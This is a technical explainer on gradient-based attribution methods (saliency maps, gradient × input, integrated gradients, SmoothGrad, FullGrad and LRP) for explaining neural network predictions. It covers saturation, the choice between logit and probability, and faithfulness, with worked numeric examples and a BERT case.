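# Gradient-based saliency and integrated gradients as explanations of model predictions

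## What is being scored, and how a transformer classifier reads its input

Gradient-based attribution methods are used to explain a single prediction of a neural network. They use the network's derivatives to score how much each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, contributed to the output. Papers on the idea go back at least to 2010. Three well-known versions are the plain gradient, gradient × input, and integrated gradients (IG). A doctor might use one of them to see which parts of a retinal photograph a model's diagnosis is based on, and a developer might use one to find out why a model gets certain sentences wrong.

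### One input, one output, one score per feature

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, treats a network as a function F that takes n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns one number between 0 and 1. An attribution is a list of n numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x) relative to a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for "no information", such as an all-black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan use a baseline because, they argue, people assign blame by comparison, and when people call something a cause, they have in mind what would have happened without it.

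Most classifiers have one output per class, so explaining a prediction requires choosing which output to explain. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, note that the usual choice is the output for the correct class. They also describe the usual display, a heatmap with features that raise the chosen output in red and features that lower it in blue.

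The definition doesn't specify what "contribution" means, and much of the disagreement over these methods starts there. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the ambiguity with two investments that determine a person's capital in ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Either investment can correctly be ranked above the other, depending on the question. The next dollar should go into the second, which returns about ten times as much per dollar, but the first accounts for more of the final $115,000, contributing $105,000 against $10,000.

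### Derivatives and the backward pass

The derivative of an output with respect to one feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount and the other features stay fixed. If the derivative is 2, raising the feature by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.02. The derivative describes the slope only at the current input, and the slope may be quite different after a larger step. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one per feature.

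A network is a long chain of simple operations, so its derivatives can be computed with the chain rule of calculus. Hanada (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* that one multiplies the derivatives of the successive steps and, where a quantity affects the output by several routes, adds the products for each route. Backpropagation does this calculation from the output backward.

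The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) works through the example f = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5. The forward pass computes and stores ln 2 = 0.693, the product 10, and sin 5 = −0.959, which combine to give f = 11.652. The backward pass starts at the output, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and works back to the inputs. x₁ affects the output through the logarithm (derivative 1/2) and the product (derivative 5), so the derivative with respect to x₁ is their sum, 5.5. x₂ affects it through the product (derivative 2) and the sine term (derivative −cos 5, or −0.284), which gives 1.716. A single backward pass computes both derivatives, and one pass would also be enough for a function with ten thousand inputs.

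This saves computation compared with nudging each feature in turn, which requires a separate run of the network for every feature. According to the survey, a full gradient typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function once, while the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at often four to five times. In the survey's timing test on a function of 50 variables, the backward pass took about twice as long as evaluating the function, while nudging took about 29 times as long as evaluating it. But the backward pass needs more memory, because the computer must keep the intermediate values of the forward pass.

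Training computes the derivatives of an error with respect to the network's weights. Gradient-based attribution uses the same method, but it holds the weights fixed and computes the derivatives of an output with respect to the input.

### ReLU, logits and probabilities

Each unit in a simple network forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and passes the result through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

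Take a network with two input features and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1)
h₂ = ReLU(2x₂ − x₁)
z = h₁ + 4h₂

At the input (3, 1) the first unit receives 4 and passes on 4. The second receives −1 and passes on 0, so z = 4. The derivatives of z are 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, and all of that comes through the first unit. The second unit adds nothing in spite of its large weight, since a small change in either feature leaves it at 0. (Flat stretches of this kind are behind the best-known failure of the plain gradient.)

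The number z is a logit, a raw class score that can take any value. If the model outputs a single logit, the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns it into a probability, here 0.982. Models with several classes usually use softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1.

Explaining the logit and explaining the probability give different scores, each correct for its own output. The slope of the sigmoid at z = 4 is only 0.018, so the derivatives of the probability in the small network are 0.035 and −0.018 instead of 2 and −1. Under softmax, the scores can differ by more than a scale factor. Hanada points out that adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 102 and 100. A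 feature that raises both logits at the same rate therefore has a positive derivative for the logit and a derivative of zero for the probability.

### One sentence through BERT

Google researchers released the language model BERT in 2018, and it is still often studied. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) first trained it to fill in hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuned copies on labelled examples for particular tasks. Suppose one copy sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and the review is "The plot was unwatchable".

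The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 in BERT. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones, so "unwatchable" might become "un", "watch" and "able". It also adds a classification marker at the start and a separator marker at the end. That makes eight tokens, each with an ID number that gives its place in the vocabulary.

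The model next uses each token's ID to select a column from a large learned matrix, which has one column per vocabulary entry (Phuong and Hutter, 2022, *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*). That column is the token's embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. The model adds two learned vectors of the same length to it. One encodes the token's position, and the other, the segment embedding, marks whether the token belongs to the first or the second sentence when the input is a pair. In the copy of the BERT code on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, layer normalization then recentres and rescales each token's vector using that vector's own mean and spread. The eight token vectors that enter the main body of the network therefore contain 8 × 768 = 6,144 numbers.

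The body is a stack of 12 layers of the transformer type, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between tokens:

1. Learned matrices turn every token's vector into three others, a query, a key and a value.
2. For a given token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token in the sentence and divides by the square root of the vectors' length.
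3. Softmax turns these numbers into weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.
4. The output for that token is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

Each layer runs twelve of these attention heads in parallel and combines their outputs. It then adds the token's earlier vector and applies layer normalization. Next, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately, and the layer adds the network's input to its output and normalizes again.

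Attention in BERT runs in both directions, so after a single layer the vector at the position of "plot" already contains information from "un" and "able". Attribution methods therefore usually score the vectors that enter the first layer, where each still belongs to one token. Sundararajan and colleagues objected to using attention weights as importance scores because this ignores every other route by which a token can influence the output. They were writing about an older type of network, but BERT has such routes too.

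After the last layer, the classifier uses only the classification marker's vector. It multiplies that vector by a matrix with one row of 768 weights per class, which gives two logits here, and softmax turns them into probabilities.

### Why the derivatives belong to vectors

A token ID is a label, so a derivative with respect to it has no meaning: there is no token between 2,045 and 2,046, and the two may be unrelated. The entries of a token's embedding are real numbers that can change by as little as 0.001, and the model's score has a derivative with respect to each of them.

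This has two consequences. First, the derivatives describe small moves to vectors that almost never match a word. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the all-zero vector they recommend as a baseline for text is likewise not a valid input. Second, the backward pass returns 768 numbers per token, which the user has to reduce to one score, for instance by taking the length of the vector of derivatives (its L2 norm) or its dot product with the embedding. Different reductions can rank the words differently.

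The analyst must also choose which vectors to treat as the input. The word embedding and its sum with the position and segment embeddings have identical derivatives, because addition passes a derivative through unchanged. But their values differ, so any method that multiplies by the input gives different results. After the first layer normalization, the derivatives differ too.

### The three formulas

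F is the chosen output, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. The last column shows the result of each formula for the logit z of the small ReLU network at (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline for IG.

| Method | Score for feature i | Scores for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ | 2 and −1 |
| Gradient × input | xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ | 6 and −1 |
| Integrated gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα | 4.8 and −0.8 |

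A saliency map, in the usual sense, shows the absolute value of the plain gradient and so drops the signs. The integral in the IG formula averages the derivative along the straight line from baseline to input, which the point x′ + α(x − x′) traces as α runs from 0 to 1. In the small network, the first unit is off for the first fifth of that line and on for the rest, so the average derivatives are 1.6 and −0.8. Multiplying them by the changes in the features, 3 and 1, gives the scores in the table.

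### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the film-review classifier bases its decisions mostly on punctuation. A heatmap that highlights "unwatchable" would satisfy nearly any reader, but it would be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of it. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

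Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, since people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions whose heatmaps highlighted content words, and would make better decisions, even though the heatmaps showed nothing about how the model worked.

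Plausibility and faithfulness are usually measured separately. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists overlap with the words that human annotators marked as a test of plausibility. One common test of faithfulness deletes the highlighted words and records how far the model's confidence falls. This test is still indirect, because nobody can observe a model's decision process and compare the explanation with it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available proxies rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. It considers validating faithfulness an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier called for measuring degrees of faithfulness on particular models, tasks and inputs, because they expected every method to fail a yes-or-no standard.

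### The word "sensitivity"

"Sensitivity" has several meanings in this literature. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* uses it for the derivative itself. Sundararajan and colleagues gave the name to two axioms: sensitivity(a) requires a nonzero score for a feature that alone accounts for a change in the output, and sensitivity(b) requires a score of zero for a feature the function never depends on. Ancona and colleagues added Sensitivity-n, which holds when the scores of any n features add up to the change in the output caused by removing them. Palikhe and colleagues use the word for a defect in which scores shift when the model's configuration changes but its decisions hardly do. "Stability" is a clearer name for a related property, that scores don't jump when the input changes slightly. A method can satisfy sensitivity(a) and still be unstable, so "sensitive" may be meant as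 praise or as criticism.

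## The gradient at the input and the problem of saturation

The plain gradient is the oldest of the three methods. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) used the gradient of the positive class's probability at the input to explain a two-class model's prediction. They tested this on a model that predicted whether chemical compounds cause mutations. Compounds with an epoxide group mostly had positive derivatives for that feature, as chemists would expect, but in steroids the derivatives were slightly negative. Steroids are immune to the mutagenic effect of epoxides, and a single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have hidden this exception.

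Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to deep image classifiers. If a class score were a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight would give the pixel's importance. Near a given image, a weighted sum approximates a deep network's score, and the weights are the score's derivatives with respect to the pixels. Their saliency map shows the absolute value of each pixel's derivative or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. The brightest pixels are those where a small change affects the score most.

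They expected such pixels to lie on the object, and used the maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet challenge. With five guesses per image, their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained to locate objects. That is a respectable result for a network trained only on image labels, but it tests whether the maps find the object, not whether the network relied on those pixels.

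Without signs, a saliency map of the small ReLU network above would not show that raising the second feature lowers the score. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison for this reason. Losing the signs may matter little for photographs. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that the derivatives are negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one, so the sign depends on how the ball contrasts with its background. In their experience, absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, while signs were informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. For text, taking the L2 norm of a token's derivatives also removes the signs, so the result cannot distinguish words that favour a class from words that count against it.

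### Two worked examples of saturation

Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with one input and one ReLU, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

| x | ReLU(1 − x) | f(x) | Slope of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Going from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. Since x is the only feature, it must account for the whole change, yet the gradient at 2 is zero. Using the gradient as x's score therefore violates sensitivity(a). Integrated gradients also include the slope between 0 and 1, so they give x a score of 1. The zero gradient correctly describes the effect of a small change to x, but it is a mistake to read it as showing that x didn't matter.

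The second example, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, has two inputs. The network computes y = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) in two steps:

h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)
y = 1 − h

At (1, 1) the hidden unit receives −1 and passes on 0, so y = 1 and both derivatives are zero. An obvious remedy is to give up on derivatives and delete features instead, but that fails as well. With x₁ set to 0, the sum is still 1 and y stays at 1, and the same happens with x₂. Only deleting both brings y down to 0. A film review with two words of high praise, either of which is enough to push the model's score to its ceiling, would behave in the same way. (Integrated gradients give each feature 0.5.)

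Baehrens and colleagues had already discussed zero derivatives. They describe three clusters of points in a row, with the middle cluster belonging to a different class from the other two. The class probability peaks at the centre of the middle cluster, so the gradient there is zero. Second derivatives show that the horizontal coordinate matters at that point, though not in which direction. But Baehrens and colleagues concede that where the probability is completely flat, second derivatives give no meaningful explanation either.

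A unit can also have a zero gradient because its input features cancel out. In *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider a unit ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂) that helps to predict heart attacks. Here x₁ stands for chest pain and x₂ for pain that gets worse with breathing, which makes a heart attack less likely. For a patient with both, the unit receives −0.1 and outputs 0, and both derivatives are zero. Without x₂ the output would have been 0.9, so x₂ was decisive. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) miss this too, because the unit is off all along the line from there to the patient's input. In the simple layered networks that Dejl and colleagues tested, an average of 49% of units were in conflicts that gradient-based methods fail to account for.

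### Saturation at the output and inside the network

The sigmoid at the end of a classifier is another source of flatness, and a much less harmful one. For a model with a single logit z and probability p, the chain rule gives

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) × ∂z/∂xᵢ

The factor p(1 − p) is the slope of the sigmoid. It falls from 0.0177 at a logit of 4 to 0.000335 at a logit of 8, so the same logit gradient gives a probability gradient about 53 times smaller.

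But the factor is positive and identical for every feature. In a BERT classifier with one logit, it multiplies all 768 derivatives of every token, so L2 norms and dot products all shrink in the same proportion. This changes neither the ranking of the tokens nor a heatmap scaled to its own largest value. The factor matters only when someone compares the size of scores between inputs, or when the numbers are so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

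Using the logit instead of the probability removes this factor, but the gradient can still be zero where the network saturates internally. Suppose the logit is z = 4 × min(x₁ + x₂, 1) + 0.1x₃. At (1, 1, 1), its derivatives with respect to x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 0, 0 and 0.1, so x₃ ranks as the most important feature. But setting x₃ to 0 lowers the logit by only 0.1, while setting both x₁ and x₂ to 0 lowers it by 4. Internal saturation can change the ranking because it doesn't affect all features equally.

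### Softmax over several classes

With several classes, the logit and the probability can rank features differently. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the relation. For class c it comes to

∂p_c/∂x = p_c × (∂z_c/∂x − Σᵢ pᵢ ∂zᵢ/∂x)

The bracket contains the slope of the class's own logit minus an average of all the logits' slopes, weighted by the probabilities. That average differs from feature to feature, so no common factor links the two gradients. For example, suppose the probabilities of three classes are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

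| Feature | Slopes of the three logits | Slope of the first probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 1 | 0.12 |
| B | 1, −1, 0 | 0.42 |

The gradient of the first logit is much larger for A than for B. But increasing A raises the main competing logit just as fast, so the gradient of the probability is larger for B.

For two classes, the formula reduces to p₁p₂ × (∂z₁/∂x − ∂z₂/∂x). Explaining the probability given by a film-review classifier with a positive and a negative logit therefore means ranking features by the gradient of the difference between the logits. The gradient of the positive logit alone may give a different order.

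Researchers disagree about whether to take the gradient of a class's raw score (its logit) or its probability. Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores when they generated images to maximize a class, because a class's probability can also rise when the other classes' scores fall. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities because training acts on them. They argue that for a correctly classified example, the gradient of the correct class's probability captures a feature's whole effect on the training loss, which no single logit's gradient does. They make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, which may do better with logits. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the results of gradient-based methods differed significantly between the two outputs, with logits giving better localization.

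### Adding one function to every logit

A more basic objection to logit gradients is that they can change arbitrarily while the model's predictions stay the same. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows this by adding the same function g(x) of the input to every logit. Like the constant shift described earlier, this leaves every probability unchanged for every input, but it changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g, which can be anything. For example, a g that depends strongly on one irrelevant word could make that word dominate the saliency map.

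Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified the image classifier VGG19 by adding to every logit ten times the summed activity in the top left corner of the last pooling layer. They drew heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients at a late layer instead of at the pixels. The heatmaps for logits highlighted the top left corner, whether the picture showed a football or a dog, while the heatmaps for probabilities were unchanged. Because the addition has no effect on the loss, further training wouldn't remove it.

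This proves that a logit's gradient can be unrelated to the model's decisions, but not that ordinary training produces such a g. Srinivas and Fleuret also ask why the maps usually look sensible. They hypothesize that the logits also serve as a rough model of what images of each class look like, so the gradient points toward more typical images.

To test it, they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, with penalties that improved or worsened this implicit model. They then replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients and measured accuracy. Gradients from the improved classifiers were best at finding pixels the classifier could do without, and gradients from the worsened one were worst. The improved classifiers' gradients also explained a standard network better than its own gradients did, so a network's own gradients can hardly show directly how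 it decides. They advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients. With two classes, one can instead use the gradient of the difference between the logits, where g cancels out and the shrinking factor p₁p₂ is absent.

### Noisy gradients and SmoothGrad

Explaining the probability or the loss removes the effect of a function g added to every logit, but small ripples can still distort the gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret note that adding a small, rapid oscillation to a loss barely changes its value but can greatly change its gradient. For instance, x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its derivative varies between −9 and 11.

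Gradients can also fluctuate sharply in real networks. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image along a line so short that its two ends looked identical. The network classified every point on the line correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel, measured relative to the largest in the image, fluctuated strongly. ReLUs contribute to this because their slope jumps. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x − 10), whose slope goes from 0 to 1 as x passes 10, although the output hardly changes.

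The input gradient can become noisier as a network gets deeper. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied untrained ReLU networks with random weights. The gradient is a sum over the paths from input to output whose units are all on. For two typical inputs, about half the units that are on for one are also on for the other, so the share of common paths halves with every layer. The correlation between the two gradients is 1/2ᴸ after L layers, or about 0.001 at ten layers. In a 24-layer network, the gradient plotted against the input looked like white noise.

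Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decline to roughly 1/√L when combined with batch normalization. BERT has skip connections too, though the theorem doesn't cover attention or layer normalization. Balduzzi and colleagues also expect shattering to decrease during training, so their result makes it plausible that a trained model's saliency map is noisy, but doesn't measure that noise.

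SmoothGrad is the best-known remedy. It adds random noise to the input n times and averages the resulting gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σₖ ∇F(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution

In the rippled example above, the average comes out close to 1, the slope of the underlying trend. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well and that the maps changed little beyond 50 samples. (Baehrens and colleagues had suggested averaging gradients over a window around the input, to dampen the effect of outliers in the training data.)

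With many samples, SmoothGrad's average approaches the gradient of a blurred version of the model, which averages the original model's outputs over nearby inputs. SmoothGrad therefore explains a slightly different function. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) similarly concludes that the result is approximately the ordinary gradient plus terms that depend on higher derivatives and the noise level. The user chooses that level, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that studies should report such choices because no attribution method is free of assumptions. The noise can also push pixels outside their valid range, which, according to *AdaptGrad* (2024), adds further noise to almost every SmoothGrad map.

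Averaging the gradient over inputs with modest noise does not solve saturation either. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 moves only about 4 in 10,000 samples below 1, where the gradient is nonzero, so the average gradient is about 0.0004.

The original evidence for SmoothGrad was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged its maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients. This is evidence that the maps look plausible to people, and the researchers acknowledge that the scattered pixels in the raw maps might faithfully show what the network does.

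In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) ran a harder test on three image datasets. They replaced the pixels that a method ranked highest with an average colour, trained new networks on the altered images, and measured how far accuracy fell. Plain gradients did no better than a random ranking, and SmoothGrad did worse than a single gradient. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

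As Hooker and colleagues discuss, the test is limited because the retrained networks are not the one being explained and can rely on redundant pixels. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 63.5% when a random 90% of pixels were removed. Even so, VarGrad's success poses a problem for the argument for smoothing, because VarGrad scores a pixel by how much its derivative fluctuates, and SmoothGrad averages out those fluctuations as noise.

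## Multiplying the gradient by the input

The plain gradient depends on how steeply the output changes with a feature, but not on how much of that feature the input contains. Gradient × input adds this by multiplying each derivative by the feature's value. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, found that the multiplication substantially improved saliency maps. They also gave the product a meaning, as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the feature to zero:

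F(x) − F(x with xᵢ = 0) ≈ xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

In a linear model the estimate is exact, because removing a feature changes the output by its coefficient times its value. In other models it assumes that the slope at the input stays the same as the feature goes to zero. The small ReLU network from the first section shows how this assumption can fail. At (3, 1) the logit is 4 and the scores are 6 and −1. Setting x₂ to 0 raises the logit to 5, as its score of −1 implies. Setting x₁ to 0 should lower the logit by 6, to −2, but the logit rises to 8, because the first unit switches off and the second, with its large weight, switches on.

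In a BERT classifier, each token's embedding has 768 numbers. Multiplying each number by its derivative and adding the products gives the dot product of the embedding and the gradient, which estimates the effect of replacing the embedding with zeros.

### Local and global attribution

Ancona and colleagues argue that multiplying the gradient by the input sharpens the pictures and also turns a local attribution into a global one. A local attribution describes how the output responds to tiny changes around the input, while a global attribution describes the effect of a feature's presence compared with a baseline.

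In Ancona and colleagues' example of the two investments, the returns per dollar are local scores, which would be the same for any portfolio, and the amounts that each investment adds to the final capital are global scores. They think local scores are useful for constructing adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, but that people usually want global scores from an explanation. That seems right for text, since a word like "unwatchable" can't be added to a review in small amounts.

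But gradient × input answers the global question using only local information. This does no harm in a linear model, where the slope is the same everywhere. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, put a limit on the error for smooth models. They consider any method that meets three conditions:

- its scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline;
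- a feature that the model never uses gets zero;
- the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of the scores for each.

With a baseline of zero, the scores of any such method equal gradient × input plus a remainder. If the scores also change smoothly with the model, the remainder is at most LdM/2, where d is the number of features, M is the model's greatest curvature and L measures how much the scores change when the model changes. All these methods therefore agree when the curvature is zero. But the bound may be very loose for an input with thousands of features, and it guarantees little for ReLU networks, whose slopes change abruptly. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the result to ReLU networks by smoothing them, but the closer the smoothed network is to the original, the greater its curvature.

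### Why the scores add up without biases

For one class of networks, the scores of gradient × input add up exactly to the output. The proof uses Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions, which applies to any differentiable function with F(kx) = kF(x) for every positive k:

1. Hold x fixed and differentiate both sides with respect to k.
2. By the chain rule, the left side becomes Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂F(kx)/∂xᵢ, with the derivatives taken at the point kx. The right side becomes F(x).
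3. Set k = 1, which gives Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ = F(x).

A ReLU network has this property if it has no bias terms, the constants that units add to their weighted sums. Doubling the input then doubles every weighted sum in the first layer. Since ReLU(2a) = 2 ReLU(a), the layer's outputs double too, and so on through the network up to the logit. The same holds for any positive factor. The argument fails only at inputs where the network has no gradient, which can happen when a unit's weighted sum is exactly 0.

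For F = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) at (1, 3), the output is 5. The derivatives are 2 and 1, so multiplying them by the inputs gives scores of 2 and 3, which add up to the output. The plain gradient ranks x₁ first, while gradient × input ranks x₂ first.

In *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) used the scaling property to show that integrated gradients with a zero baseline and gradient × input give identical scores in a network without biases. The gradient in such a network is the same at every point on the line from zero to the input, so its average over the line equals its value at the input. Gradient × input needs only one backward pass. They trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the model's five highest-scoring classes, and the gap is the average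 relative difference between the two methods' scores.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without | Gap with biases | Gap without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.2% | 78.5% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.4% | 90.3% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.6% | 91.1% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points, and the small gaps that remained came from approximating the integral numerically. The large gaps in the ordinary networks matter more to most users, because nearly all trained models have biases. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) points out that the result doesn't directly extend to networks with biases or to other baselines. BERT has biases, and its layer normalization would break the scaling property even without them.

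### Scores for the biases

Adding a bias of −4 to the example gives F = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 4), which lowers the output at (1, 3) from 5 to 1. The ReLU's input is still positive, so the derivatives remain 2 and 1, and the scores remain 2 and 3. Their sum now exceeds the output by 4.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, recover the difference by giving the biases scores as well. They treat each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so Euler's theorem applies to it:

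F(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ × ∂F/∂bⱼ

In the example, the derivative with respect to the bias is 1, which gives the bias a score of −4, and 2 + 3 − 4 = 1. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checked the identity numerically and found an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. The check works only with dropout off. (Dropout disables random units during training, so with dropout on, each pass would use a different network.)

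A deep network has an explicit bias for almost every unit, and it also has hidden ones. Srinivas and Fleuret treat the running averages stored by batch normalization as hidden biases, and observe that these are often much larger than the explicit biases. For nonlinear functions other than ReLU, they also count the difference between the function's output and its slope times its input. The scores then add up to the network's output by definition, so the correct sum is weaker evidence that they are informative.

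It is also unclear what a user should do with a bias score. In the saturated example from the previous section, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the whole output of 1 is attributed to the first constant and still nothing to x. Srinivas and Fleuret regard this as an advantage over methods that need a baseline. The scores correctly add up to the output, but a user who wants to know which feature was responsible learns only that a constant was.

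Bias scores are easier to use in image networks, where each convolutional unit corresponds to a place in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret's FullGrad map adds up the absolute values of the bias scores and of gradient × input at each location. When they deleted the pixels that each method ranked lowest, the output of a VGG-16 classifier changed least with FullGrad's ranking. FullGrad also did best in a deletion-and-retraining test on CIFAR-100. However, the map no longer adds up to the output, because it drops signs and rescales each layer. The map also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). A version that kept the signs worked better when the task was to turn an 8 into a 3 by erasing pixels.

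### Equivalence with layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output value and distributes it backward through the network, layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what each one added to the unit's weighted sum. The ε-LRP variant adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by a value near zero.

In the example with the bias, the unit has a share of 1 to distribute, and its weighted sum is also 1, made up of 2 from x₁, 3 from x₂ and −4 from the bias. Dividing the share in proportion to these terms gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of 3, the same as gradient × input.

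Ancona and colleagues show when this holds by means of a modified chain rule. The ordinary derivative of an output with respect to a feature is a sum over all the paths that connect them. Each path contributes the product of its weights and of the slopes f′(z) of its nonlinear functions, where z is what a unit receives. The modified rule replaces f′(z) with another function g(z):

| Method | g(z) | Multiplied by |
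|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | f′(z) | the input |
| ε-LRP | f(z)/z | the input |
| DeepLIFT | (f(z) − f(z̄))/(z − z̄) | the change from the baseline |

In DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues developed to deal with saturation, z̄ is what the unit receives when the network's input is the baseline. For a ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, just like the slope. So ε-LRP equals gradient × input if all the nonlinear functions are ReLUs, ε is negligible, and the weighted sums include the biases. Shrikumar and colleagues proved this in 2016, as did Kindermans, Müller and colleagues the same year in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*.

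With activation functions other than ReLU, ε-LRP and gradient × input can give different scores, because gradient × input uses the function's slope and ε-LRP uses the ratio of its output to its input. For tanh, an S-shaped function, the slope at z = 2 is 0.07 but the ratio is 0.48. For the sigmoid at z = 0.01, the slope is 0.25 and the ratio is about 50, and Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP gave no meaningful scores in sigmoid networks. In a ReLU network the two methods are the same calculation, so agreement between them doesn't confirm either one. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) used this connection to show how attention and layer normalization stop gradient × input scores from adding up to the model's output.

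### The Sensitivity-n test

Ancona and colleagues also devised a test of whether global scores predict what happens when features disappear. It is based on their Sensitivity-n condition, which in symbols requires that, for every set S of n features,

Σ_{i in S} aᵢ = F(x) − F(x with all features in S set to 0)

For n = 1, this means each score equals the effect of deleting that feature alone. When n is the total number of features, it means the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for an all-zero input.

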